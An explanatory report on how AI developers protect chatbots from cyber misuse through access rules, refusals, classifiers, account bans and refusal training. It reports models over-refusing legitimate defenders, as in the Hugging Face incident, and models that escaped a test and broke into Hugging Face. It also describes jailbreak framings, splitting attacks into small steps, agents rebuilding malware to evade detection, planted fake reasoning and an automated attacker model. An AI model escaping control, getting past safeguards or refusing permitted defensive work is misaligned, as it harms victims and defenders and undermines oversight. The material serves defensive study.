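# How AI developers guard chatbots against cyber misuse: refusals, classifiers, account bans and disruption

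## How chatbots are misused for hacking and where a developer can step in

Cyber misuse is the use of an AI model to prepare or carry out unauthorised access, theft, extortion or damage on computer systems. The models are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which produce text and computer code in answer to a written request (a prompt). The companies that build and run these models try to prevent misuse by training them to refuse some requests, running separate programs that screen prompts and answers, and closing the accounts of people they catch. Security professionals use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, often with requests that look just like an attacker's, so a developer cannot block the whole subject.

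### The stages of an attack

An intrusion usually has four stages. The first is reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds out which software a target runs, which of its machines can be reached from the internet and who works there. The attacker then gets in, typically with a stolen password, a message that tricks an employee into revealing one (phishing), or a program that uses a software flaw (an exploit). Next, the attacker moves through the network, collecting passwords with wider access rights until one opens the systems they want. The last stage is theft or damage. Criminals copy customer data and demand money not to publish it, while spies copy mailboxes and try to stay unnoticed.

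A chatbot can act as an adviser, answering questions while a person carries out the attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describes early examples from five government-linked groups. For reconnaissance, a Russian-linked group used the model to research satellite communication and radar, and a North Korean-linked group used it to look for experts on defence in the Asia-Pacific region. Three of the five had the model draft text that was probably meant for phishing. An Iranian-linked group, one of those three, also asked how malicious software escapes detection, and a Chinese-linked group asked how a running program can hide on a computer, which would help an attacker who had already broken in. OpenAI described no case in which a model took part in a theft.

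An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can run commands, read the results and choose the next step by itself, for hours if need be. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, gives examples from every stage of an attack. One espionage operator, whom Anthropic links to Russia, used AI to build target lists, set up phishing sites, run commands inside victims' networks and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected the operator's malicious software, agents rebuilt it until it escaped detection. People still picked the targets and reviewed the stolen data, but in most of the cyber operations Anthropic described, AI either carried out the attack or directed it.

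How much this misuse matters depends on uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with other available tools. Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. In one intrusion, the attacker went from a single stolen developer token (a code that stands in for a login) to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic's investigators judge that campaigns of this size would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an expert estimate, because nobody ran the same attacks without AI for comparison. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, so they may not be typical.

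### From the first threat reports to the "Critical" rating

Public reporting on this misuse began in earnest in February 2024, when OpenAI closed the accounts of the five groups and judged that GPT-4, its best model at the time, offered attackers only "limited, incremental" help beyond ordinary tools. Microsoft, its partner in the investigation, published its own findings the same day, and the two companies set out principles that included blocking attackers' accounts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers’ use of AI models* (2024). Such reports then became regular. OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) a year later, and Anthropic published three reports in 2025, the last of which documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign of largely autonomous attacks. OpenAI's ratings of its own models' cyber capabilities rose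 over the same period. Under its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities, the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of the "High" level for cybersecurity, though OpenAI expected its models to reach that level soon. In February 2026, the model's successor became the first that the company treated as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines High as removing the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but treated it as High as a precaution because it had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests.

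By December 2026 the leading models were well past that point. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as "Critical", the level above High. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal alone. Anthropic limits Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for hacking work, to vetted organisations. The public gets Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On 1 December the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published outside evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It had built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately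 planted way in, and asked the models to take administrative control of the network's research systems. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so they measure what the models can do, not the help a member of the public would get. Some conditions also favoured the attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that there were no security staff to respond, a Windows protection was disabled, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent might have improved the results. Evidence on the best-defended targets is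 mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a working attack on the official release of a widely used browser, which took the model 41 hours in total, but in tests by the security firm Irregular, Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. Real attackers have succeeded with weaker models. Every intrusion in Anthropic's 2026 report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable or Mythos models.

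### What the developer can see and switch off

A developer can monitor and interrupt only what passes through computers it controls. Most people use a model through an account on a website or app. The developer can usually link a conversation to that account, and often to payment details, and can suspend the account at any time.

Programs can use the same models through an API key, a secret code that charges their use to the key's owner and identifies it as the owner's. The developer sees less here, because a company that has built its own product on a model may send thousands of users' requests through one key, making them all look like one customer. OpenAI therefore lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one abuser without affecting the others. In a case that Anthropic investigated, intruders used a stolen key, which was in a victim's name,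 for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Revoking a stolen key also cuts off any software its owner still runs on it.

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can run on the user's machine, but the model behind them normally stays on the developer's servers. The model sends each command from there and receives the results before choosing the next one. The developer can therefore follow the work in some detail and stop it by stopping the model, but it cannot delete a program that the agent has written to the user's disk. Codex also has a sandbox, a closed-off environment that by default denies the agent network access and limits which files it can change. This protects users from an agent's mistakes and from malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. It does little to stop a malicious user, who can approve commands outside the sandbox.

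Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. The developer can't close the user's account or read logs of what they do, and the user can remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. Much of the software used around a model is also outside the developer's control. Anthropic points to public attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which give anyone who downloads them much of the software that the state-linked operators of 2025 had to assemble themselves.

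### One request on its way through the safeguards

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to check a company's web server for a certain flaw and, if it is there, to write an exploit for it. The user could be a thief or a tester the company has hired.

Access rules apply before there is any request to judge. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI required users to log in before they could use its advanced cyber capabilities, and those who often made risky requests had to verify their identity to keep that access. For Mythos 5.2, an organisation must pass Anthropic's vetting before it can send its first prompt. These rules are purely preventive and depend on the developer being able to tell honest applicants from dishonest ones.

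Next, the model itself can refuse. OpenAI trains its models to help with ordinary security questions and to decline harmful actions against other people's systems, such as stealing passwords. For requests that fall in between, the model may give a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail. A refusal acts before the harm, since the user doesn't get the exploit. But the model has little information beyond the conversation, so it can be hard to tell a security tester from a thief who claims to be one.

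Safety classifiers are separate systems that read requests or answers during the exchange and flag or block dangerous ones. In OpenAI's system, a fast program first checks whether the text concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the type of security content and determines whether the user may see it. The system can block the answer or pass the work to a less capable model, which for GPT-5.3-Codex was GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. When the user only wants the text of an exploit, the block comes before any harm, but an agent that has been working for an hour may already be inside somebody's network when it is blocked.

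Some misuse becomes visible only over many requests. OpenAI mapped how attackers could cause severe harm with its models and found that the most serious cyber risk is easier to assess in whole campaigns than in single actions. It warns that an attacker may get some help by splitting a plan into small steps that each look harmless. Flagged sessions therefore go to closer automated analysis and, in certain high-risk cases, to human reviewers. This review happens after the model has answered, and perhaps after the first break-in, but a campaign can last for weeks, so reviewers may still catch it partway through. The review depends on stored records, which Anthropic keeps for 30 days by default for Mythos traffic. For customers whose agreements rule out any retention, the company is preparing automated monitoring of data that stays on the customer's own systems.

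The developer bases any action against an account on what the review finds. OpenAI counts strikes against each account and can warn the user, withdraw the advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. These measures come too late for the victims of earlier requests, but they can prevent further ones. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also applies a stricter setting to accounts it considers higher-risk, so that the model refuses a wider range of security requests from them. A banned attacker keeps any exploits or stolen passwords they already have, and OpenAI lists the return of banned users under new identities among its remaining risks.

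The last step is sharing evidence. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that after banning the accounts, investigators use their findings to improve the company's classifiers and policies and, where relevant, inform governments, security partners and the public. This comes too late to protect an organisation that has already been robbed, but another on the attacker's list may still have time to block the server the attack will come from. Developers also receive information from others. OpenAI drew on joint work and shared intelligence with Microsoft to disrupt the five groups of 2024.

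## Which security requests are refused, and for whom

### Why attackers and defenders ask for the same things

A company that wants to secure its web server has to look for the same weaknesses a thief would. Often it must also attack a copy of the server, because a flaw that looks serious in the code may be harmless in practice. Many companies pay outsiders to do this work. Penetration testers try to break into a client's systems with the client's permission. Red teams imitate a whole attack, including trying to stay unnoticed. Bug bounty hunters look for flaws in the products of companies that pay for reports of them.

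Defenders also handle attackers' tools after a break-in. Someone investigating an intrusion may give a model the commands the intruder ran and ask what those commands did. An analyst taking apart malicious software (malware) may ask how it survives a restart, and the answer could also help someone writing malware.

Whether a security request is legitimate depends mostly on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and a model can't observe either. Developers therefore refuse the riskier kinds of requests from the general public and loosen the safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked.

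### Where Anthropic and OpenAI draw the line

Anthropic published its rules for security requests when it brought back Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of today's Fable 5.2, after a suspension in June 2026. The rules sort requests into four classes, which the company trains its safety classifiers to tell apart.

"Prohibited use" includes ransomware, programs that wipe disks, sabotage of power or water systems, writing or improving malware, hiding from security software, and moving stolen data out of its owner's control. Anthropic intends to block all of it on Fable 5 because such help benefits attackers far more than defenders. Some of these techniques have legitimate uses. Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that defenders regularly practise evading detection, but it blocks such requests because the potential harm is high and the techniques are common in real attacks.

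"High-risk dual use" covers the daily work of penetration testers: getting into a system, gaining wider access rights, moving from machine to machine and writing exploits. It also covers security tests of industrial controls, telephone networks and payment systems. Anthropic says it blocks this class because only the context separates a legitimate test from a crime. It expects to keep the block on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows to be honest.

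"Low-risk dual use" covers activities that lean towards defence, such as scanning publicly reachable systems, collecting public information about a network and testing encryption protocols. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction. The "benign" class includes secure coding, fixing known flaws, setting up firewalls, analysing logs, responding to incidents and reverse-engineering malware. These have little potential for abuse, and Anthropic does not intend to block them.

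Anthropic treats searching for a flaw as low-risk if other widely available models could find it. If they couldn't, the search is high-risk, and Anthropic tries to block it. Writing an exploit is high-risk in either case. This policy reflects a long-held view among security professionals, shared by the US government, that finding flaws and reporting them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic makes an exception for the hardest flaws because a criminal could not get help finding them elsewhere. The exception also denies ordinary defenders help with the flaws they are least likely to find by other means. Searching for a flaw becomes low-risk once rival models can find it.

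Classifiers make mistakes near the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, so Anthropic adds what it calls a safety margin and allows only requests that look very clearly safe. As a result, it blocks many low-risk requests and some benign ones. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

OpenAI sets broadly similar limits on GPT-6 Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version reviews code and repairs flaws but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are small programs that show an attacker could use a flaw. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra with its normal safeguards completed 2.4% of requests for such programs and 7.4% of red-team tasks. For users without verified access, OpenAI's monitoring system also restricts exploits that chain several flaws together and large-scale searches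 for flaws by agents.

Anthropic and OpenAI both allow help with fixing flaws and block attack code. In deciding whether to restrict a search for flaws, Anthropic considers how hard the flaw would be to find with other models, while OpenAI considers the scale of the search. OpenAI's stricter setting for higher-risk accounts also blocks most of the dual-use help that other users get. Before the launch, OpenAI said it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intends.

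### Judging a request by its content

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general method for deciding which security requests to refuse. Most of the team worked at Irregular, the security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, and AISI paid for part of the research. The paper criticises two common approaches.

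One approach is to ban topics, or to refuse any request that matches a list of known attack techniques. This shuts out defenders, who work on the same topics, and ignores how much harm a particular answer could do. Linder and colleagues compared two nearly identical requests for a way to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Both requests fall into the same category under three standard descriptions of how attacks unfold, but experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, technically harder and less common among legitimate users, partly because malicious software is harder to detect on such a device.

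The other approach is to judge requests by their stated intent, but a malicious user can hide or invent a purpose. The team asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files with names suggesting passwords, download them and then erase the activity logs. Each model received two versions of the request, which differed only in their opening words. All three refused one version and complied with the other, so an attacker would only have needed to choose the right opening.

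Linder and colleagues instead ask experts to ignore what the user says about the purpose and rate the technical substance on five dimensions:

- Offensive action contribution is the share of an attack that the model would perform by complying, from almost nothing to nearly the whole attack.
- Offensive risk is the harm that the attack could do, taking into account how far it could spread, how easily victims could recover and how likely they would be to notice it.
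- Technical complexity is the expertise that a correct answer demonstrates, from that of a layperson to that of a specialist with ten or more years of experience.
- Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve the security of the user or the user's organisation.
- Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often honest people make such a request.

Three of these describe the answer's value to an attacker, which depends on how much it raises the chance that an attack succeeds and on the harm if it does. Contribution and complexity together give an estimate of that increase. The chance rises a great deal if the model performs most of an attack that the user lacked the skill to carry out, but hardly changes if the model repeats something that a web search would turn up.

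An answer's value to defenders depends on how much it helps them and how often they ask for it. Complexity can also add to this value, because a correct answer to a hard question gives less experienced defenders skills they lack. Linder and colleagues add up defensive value over all users but assess attack value one answer at a time. They reason that defensive benefits are spread over many people, while a few attacks cause most of the damage.

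The framework does not specify how much risk to accept. The paper gives three example policies for using the ratings to decide whether to comply. The strictest uses only two dimensions, allowing a request if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Linder and colleagues say this policy would certainly block many useful requests.

The ratings are the main weakness, because experts made them by hand and a developer would need to automate them for millions of requests. The experts also disagreed, for instance over how much skill it takes to extract data from the file where Windows networks store users' passwords. The paper shows how the policies would treat sample requests but does not test them on real traffic, so we don't know how many attackers they would stop. Rating requests one at a time also misses attacks split into small steps, as in the largely autonomous campaign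 that Anthropic reported in 2025. Linder and colleagues therefore want developers to also monitor across requests.

### One request judged in three ways

A user uploads a web application's code and asks the model to find a flaw and write an exploit to show that the flaw is real.

A topic ban on exploits stops the whole request, including the search for flaws, the part most defenders need. If the developer bans only malware, the whole request gets through, because the user has not asked for malware.

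If the model's decision depends on stated intent, the user can add that the application's owner hired them to test it. A model that accepts this claim will write the exploit for anyone who makes it, while one that rejects such claims will refuse honest testers, who can't prove in the conversation that they were hired.

Judging a request by its content starts with what the model would do. Linder and colleagues rated a very similar request by how much the model would contribute to an attack. They rated scanning the code for common flaws as a minimal contribution, and writing an exploit for any flaw it finds as a meaningful one. They rated the contribution as close to full automation if the user also wants the model to search the internet for vulnerable targets and attack them.

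The contribution is only one of five ratings. Suppose experts give the version with the exploit a medium risk and a practitioner's level of complexity. They might rate its defensive benefit as significant, since the owner can learn from a working exploit which flaw to repair first, and consider such requests quite common. The chatbot would then refuse only under the strictest of the three example policies. If the experts instead consider the benefit moderate and the request uncommon, it would also refuse under the middle policy. Reasonable experts could differ on both ratings, so the method does not guarantee agreement, but it does show what they disagree about.

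A chatbot can give a partial answer that describes the flaw and suggests a repair but leaves out the exploit. Anthropic's and OpenAI's public rules have roughly this result. The application's owner then has enough to repair the code, but a penetration tester also needs the exploit, because the client may want proof before paying for a repair.

### What refusals cost defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse requests from people defending a network. The team, from the AI data company Scale AI, used 2,390 requests that students made during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams protect working computer systems against professional attackers. The team tested three 2024 models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B.

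Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused more often when asked to strengthen a system's settings against attack (43.8%), analyse malware (34.3%) or help with incident response (18.9%). No model refused a request to analyse logs.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained attack terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because the requests with attack terms may also have asked for riskier things. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals much better from a measure of each request's overall meaning than from a check for attack terms and claims of authorisation. The models seem to have reacted more to how closely a request resembled harmful ones than to single words.

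The models refused students more often when the students said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that contained a phrase such as "blue team" (the defending side) or the name of the contest, and 11.6% of those without one. They refused 50% of requests that contained both an attack term and a claim of authorisation. When the researchers had a model rewrite requests to remove the claims but keep the technical task, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the claims themselves caused refusals, although the rewriting may have changed other wording too. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, in which attackers often pose as security researchers.

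The study's refusal rates are probably too high. In a sample of 200 answers, its automatic detector counted 50% as refusals, while human reviewers counted 35%. Some refusals were also not clearly mistakes. For example, one student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on the network. Anthropic would now put password-guessing attacks in its high-risk class and deliberately block them. The models tested are two years old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often Fable or Astra refuses.

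Defenders have complained about newer models as well. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its security staff tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models, which required submitting many real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own computers so that none of the stolen passwords in the logs left the company. This let them do in hours what would usually take days. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, now advises defenders to test an open-weight model before they need one.

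That month David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle freely only makes the United States less competitive. He cited the Chinese model Kimi K3, which had reportedly repaired 15 critical security flaws after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the figure came from one developer who had used the model, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

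Both cases look like errors under Anthropic's own classification, which treats log analysis, incident response and the repair of known flaws as benign. Anthropic says it chose the wide safety margin knowingly, accepting more false positives on Fable 5 in return for greater confidence that the classifiers catch dangerous requests. It has asked for criticism of where it draws the lines.

Anthropic has also looked for ways to help defenders without giving them the unrestricted model. It argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model towards harmful work. In August 2026 it therefore began running its code-scanning product, Claude Security, on the stronger Mythos 5 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A customer submits its own code and receives a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot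 ask Mythos for an exploit. This suits a company that wants to repair its software, but it would not have helped Hugging Face's investigators, who needed to ask open-ended questions about an attack in progress. For such work, Anthropic and OpenAI direct professionals to verified access.

### How OpenAI verifies defenders

Under verified access, a developer loosens safeguards for users after checking their identity and that their security work is legitimate. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April the company added more levels and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Since August the programme, now also known as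 Daybreak, has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks.

An individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They first secure their account with at least two sign-in methods, including a physical security key, a small device the user must have at hand to log in. The account then stops accepting passwords and codes sent by email or text message. The applicant next completes an identity check. Passing it does not guarantee approval, because OpenAI also weighs the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to improve security more widely. Organisations apply separately and describe their security work, and their administrators choose which employees or projects get access. Looser safeguards stay off until members turn them on.

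Blue makes a large difference to ordinary defensive work. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that preceded Astra, completed 5% of proof-of-concept requests without Blue and 90% with it. For red-team tasks, the share rose from 8% to 66%. But Blue made almost no difference to a harder set of requests, which included getting around login checks and chaining exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported that the model completed 1.5% of these without Blue and 2.0% with it.

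Red is meant for those harder requests. It gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained for security work. That model completed 95% of the harder set. Red requires a separate approval and stronger verification, and a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires its own approval.

The strongest general models are an exception. When OpenAI tested Astra with Blue's looser safeguards, it completed 92% of proof-of-concept requests. But OpenAI gives Blue members only the standard version of Astra and reserves the looser one for Red. A Blue member who needs a proof of concept has to use a less capable model, such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI says it is working to give Blue members looser safeguards on Astra.

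Red is open only to approved businesses and a few individuals with exceptional access. An independent researcher who writes exploits for a living cannot apply, however good their record. OpenAI also restricts access for organisations and countries it considers high-risk. Members may not resell their access or build it into products for customers, because OpenAI would then not know who was using the model.

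### How Anthropic verifies defenders

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, to organisations that secure critical software. They included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had models of similar strength. About 40 organisations had access at first, and by June 150 did, in more than 15 countries, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Classifiers recorded Glasswing partners' suspicious requests but did not block them, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation.

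Defenders outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first offered a single level of access to the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access is open to organisations and to individuals with a paid plan, including independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and volunteers who maintain open-source software. Red Team Access and Specialized Access are for organisations only, and Anthropic reviews each applicant for Specialized Access in depth together with the US government. Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, the top tier, without a new review for current models.

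The programme is for people whose work the public models block, such as those who validate exploits or run authorised penetration tests. Every tier of the programme includes Mythos 5.2, and the safeguards vary by tier, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*.

Each organisation applies once. It identifies itself and the person applying, describes its security work and attests that it has the security controls its tier requires. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days and assigns the highest tier the applicant qualifies for. By default, members must let Anthropic store their traffic for misuse reviews, though some organisations with an existing exemption can still take part.

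Approval covers work on the member's own code and systems. A security firm that wants to use the model on its clients' systems must apply again for each such service. Its clients may see only finished results, such as a report or repaired code. Anthropic is not yet reviewing applications for products that customers would operate themselves.

Anthropic may refuse access to an organisation whose main business is not cyber defence or whose identity it cannot confirm. It also considers whether a government could force the applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A competent and honest security firm can therefore be refused for reasons it cannot change, such as where it operates or whom it serves.

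### When a verified user is dishonest or hacked

Identity checks deter some criminals because a person who has shown identification is easier to trace, but they cannot show what a member will do later. A real penetration tester can attack a company that never hired them, and a security key does not show who owns the target. OpenAI requires members to attest that their work is lawful and forbids them from testing systems without the owner's explicit permission.

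Both companies therefore keep monitoring users after approving them. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time, and all its usage rules still apply. OpenAI blocks the most dangerous kinds of help even for verified users.

A thief who takes over an honest member's account gets that member's access, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted users among the threats it plans for. The physical security keys are meant to prevent this, because a password stolen through phishing is no longer enough to log in. API keys need a different protection, so Anthropic is giving members with Defense Access until 15 December 2026 to stop using them, and until then each API key expires after seven days. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered.

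According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, members of a Discord group got around one such programme between April and June 2026 and reached the restricted Mythos model. They had guessed its web address from Anthropic's naming habits and used a contractor's access. How much an intruder gains depends on which safeguards remain switched on. The model would still refuse nearly all of the most advanced requests from a stolen Daybreak Blue account, whereas the early Glasswing partners had a model whose classifiers raised warnings but blocked nothing.

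## Training the model to refuse

Developers teach a language model to refuse requests only after the first and longest phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. A model fresh from that phase will continue a request for malware just as it would a request for a recipe. Adding refusals changes the model's behavior more than its abilities. OpenAI keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the usual refusals, and uses them to measure dangerous biological skills that the public versions would decline to demonstrate.

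### From a written policy to trained behaviour

The developer first writes a policy that separates allowed requests from disallowed ones. The policy has to be detailed enough that two people checking the same answer would usually agree on whether it breaks the rules. "Refuse harmful hacking requests" is too vague. A usable rule might let the model explain a software flaw and write a fix, but not write a working exploit.

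Next, the developer collects examples of requests the model should answer and requests it should refuse. The allowed examples matter as much as the disallowed ones, especially when the two look alike. If every training example that mentions ransomware is disallowed, the model may learn to refuse any request containing the word, including one from a hospital that wants to recover its files after an attack. Training on pairs of requests that share a topic but need different answers helps the model learn to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones.

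Written questions are not enough for agents, because the harm may come from a command that the model runs an hour into a task. Since launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI has therefore added simulated working environments, built from records of real cyber-related use, where the model has to act safely as well as answer safely.

The model then learns from supervised examples. People, or another model, write a good answer to each request, and training makes those answers more likely. The model learns how to decline and how to give a partial answer. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes this stage as giving the model a prior, or starting tendency, towards good behaviour. The stage needs a finished answer for every example, so extending it takes a lot of work, and the model only copies answers that are already good.

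Reinforcement learning removes that restriction. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader, often another model given the policy, rewards the model for declining disallowed requests and for properly helping with allowed ones. Without the reward for helping, the model could earn the highest score by refusing everything.

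### What the training maximises

Researchers usually write the goal of reinforcement learning like this:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a request from the training set, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the grader's score for that answer. E is the average over all requests and answers. The model in training, π, gives every possible answer a probability, and π₀ is the starting model, usually one already trained on supervised examples. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the new model favours answers that the old one rarely gave. The developer chooses β, which sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

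The penalty for moving away from the starting model is needed because graders make mistakes. Without it, the model may learn to give answers that score well for bad reasons, such as vague text that the grader never marks down, and may lose other skills. But a strong penalty also preserves the old behaviour. Suppose the starting model refuses a certain disallowed request 5% of the time, and the grader gives one point for refusing and none for helping. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The model then refuses 28% of the time if β is 0.5, 89% if β is 0.2 and 99.9% if β is 0.1, and the rate stays below 100% for any β above zero.

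The scores also determine how cautious the model becomes with ambiguous requests. Suppose the grader deducts nine points for wrongly helping and one for wrongly refusing, and a certain kind of request is disallowed with probability p. Helping then loses 9p points on average and refusing loses 1 − p, so refusing scores better whenever p is above 10%. A model trained this way would refuse a kind of request that is harmless 85% of the time. Scoring choices like this can cause much of the trouble that defenders have with refusals, even if the training works perfectly.

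OpenAI published figures on both kinds of mistake for biology. Astra's safety score on the most severe requests was 0.998, up from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for not refusing harmless requests was 0.978, down from Sol's 0.989.

A more basic limitation of the formula is that it averages over the requests in the training set. A model can do very well on that average and still fail on kinds of requests that the set barely covers, and attackers can look for those requests.

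### Reasoning about the rules

A model that learns only from examples may pick up shallow patterns. Campbell and colleagues' study of student defenders suggested this, since the models seemed to react to how closely a request resembled harmful ones. A model that relies on such patterns is likely to refuse an innocent request with alarming wording and miss a harmful one in a new form.

Developers can train the model to reason about their rules before it answers. OpenAI introduced one such method, deliberative alignment, in 2024. A model receives a request with the text of the relevant rules, works out which rule applies and writes an answer. The developer then deletes the rules from the prompt and uses the reasoning and answer as a supervised training example, so that the trained model learns to recall the rules by itself. During reinforcement learning, a grader that can read the rules scores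 the model's answers.

Reasoning about the policy should help most with unfamiliar wording. A request for ransomware falls under the same rule whether the user asks for it outright or as part of a novel, and a model that works out what the user would end up with is more likely to recognize the request in either form. OpenAI credits reasoning with making its models both more helpful and harder to manipulate into breaking their safety rules. However, reasoning can't fill a gap in the policy, and attackers can mislead it. Wallace and colleagues describe an attack in which planted text imitated a model's reasoning and cited a policy that did not exist. The model treated the text as its own reasoning and acted on it.

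A developer can also teach a model the reasons behind the rules. A ban on writing malware may not make clear how to handle a new kind of tool that nobody foresaw. A model that has learned the reason for the ban, that such help benefits attackers far more than defenders, can apply that reason to the new tool. It should also be better at recognising harmless requests that a rule's wording happens to cover. To train Astra, OpenAI used many varied examples of how the principles in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, apply to real situations. It hopes the resulting judgement will carry over to new situations.

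The drawback of teaching a model the reasons for a rule is that a user can invent circumstances in which those reasons seem not to apply. A flat prohibition leaves less to argue about and is easier to test. The published scores don't show how much either method contributes, because they reflect all of a model's training together.

### Practising against an automated attacker

Developers routinely include jailbreaks in the training examples, but a fixed collection soon stops being useful because the model learns to resist those attacks while remaining vulnerable to others. OpenAI therefore trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models, and has used it or its predecessors in training every main model since GPT-5.2.

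Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red and the models it attacks at the same time. In a typical round, the defending model is an agent with an ordinary task, such as searching the web. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the defender leak private data, and control over one item that the defender will read. It tries drafts on the defender, revises them and submits one. Automated checks reject attacks that would need powers a real attacker wouldn't have. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task. As each side improves, the other trains against a stronger opponent. GPT-Red also faces many different defenders, so that it doesn't just learn the quirks of one.

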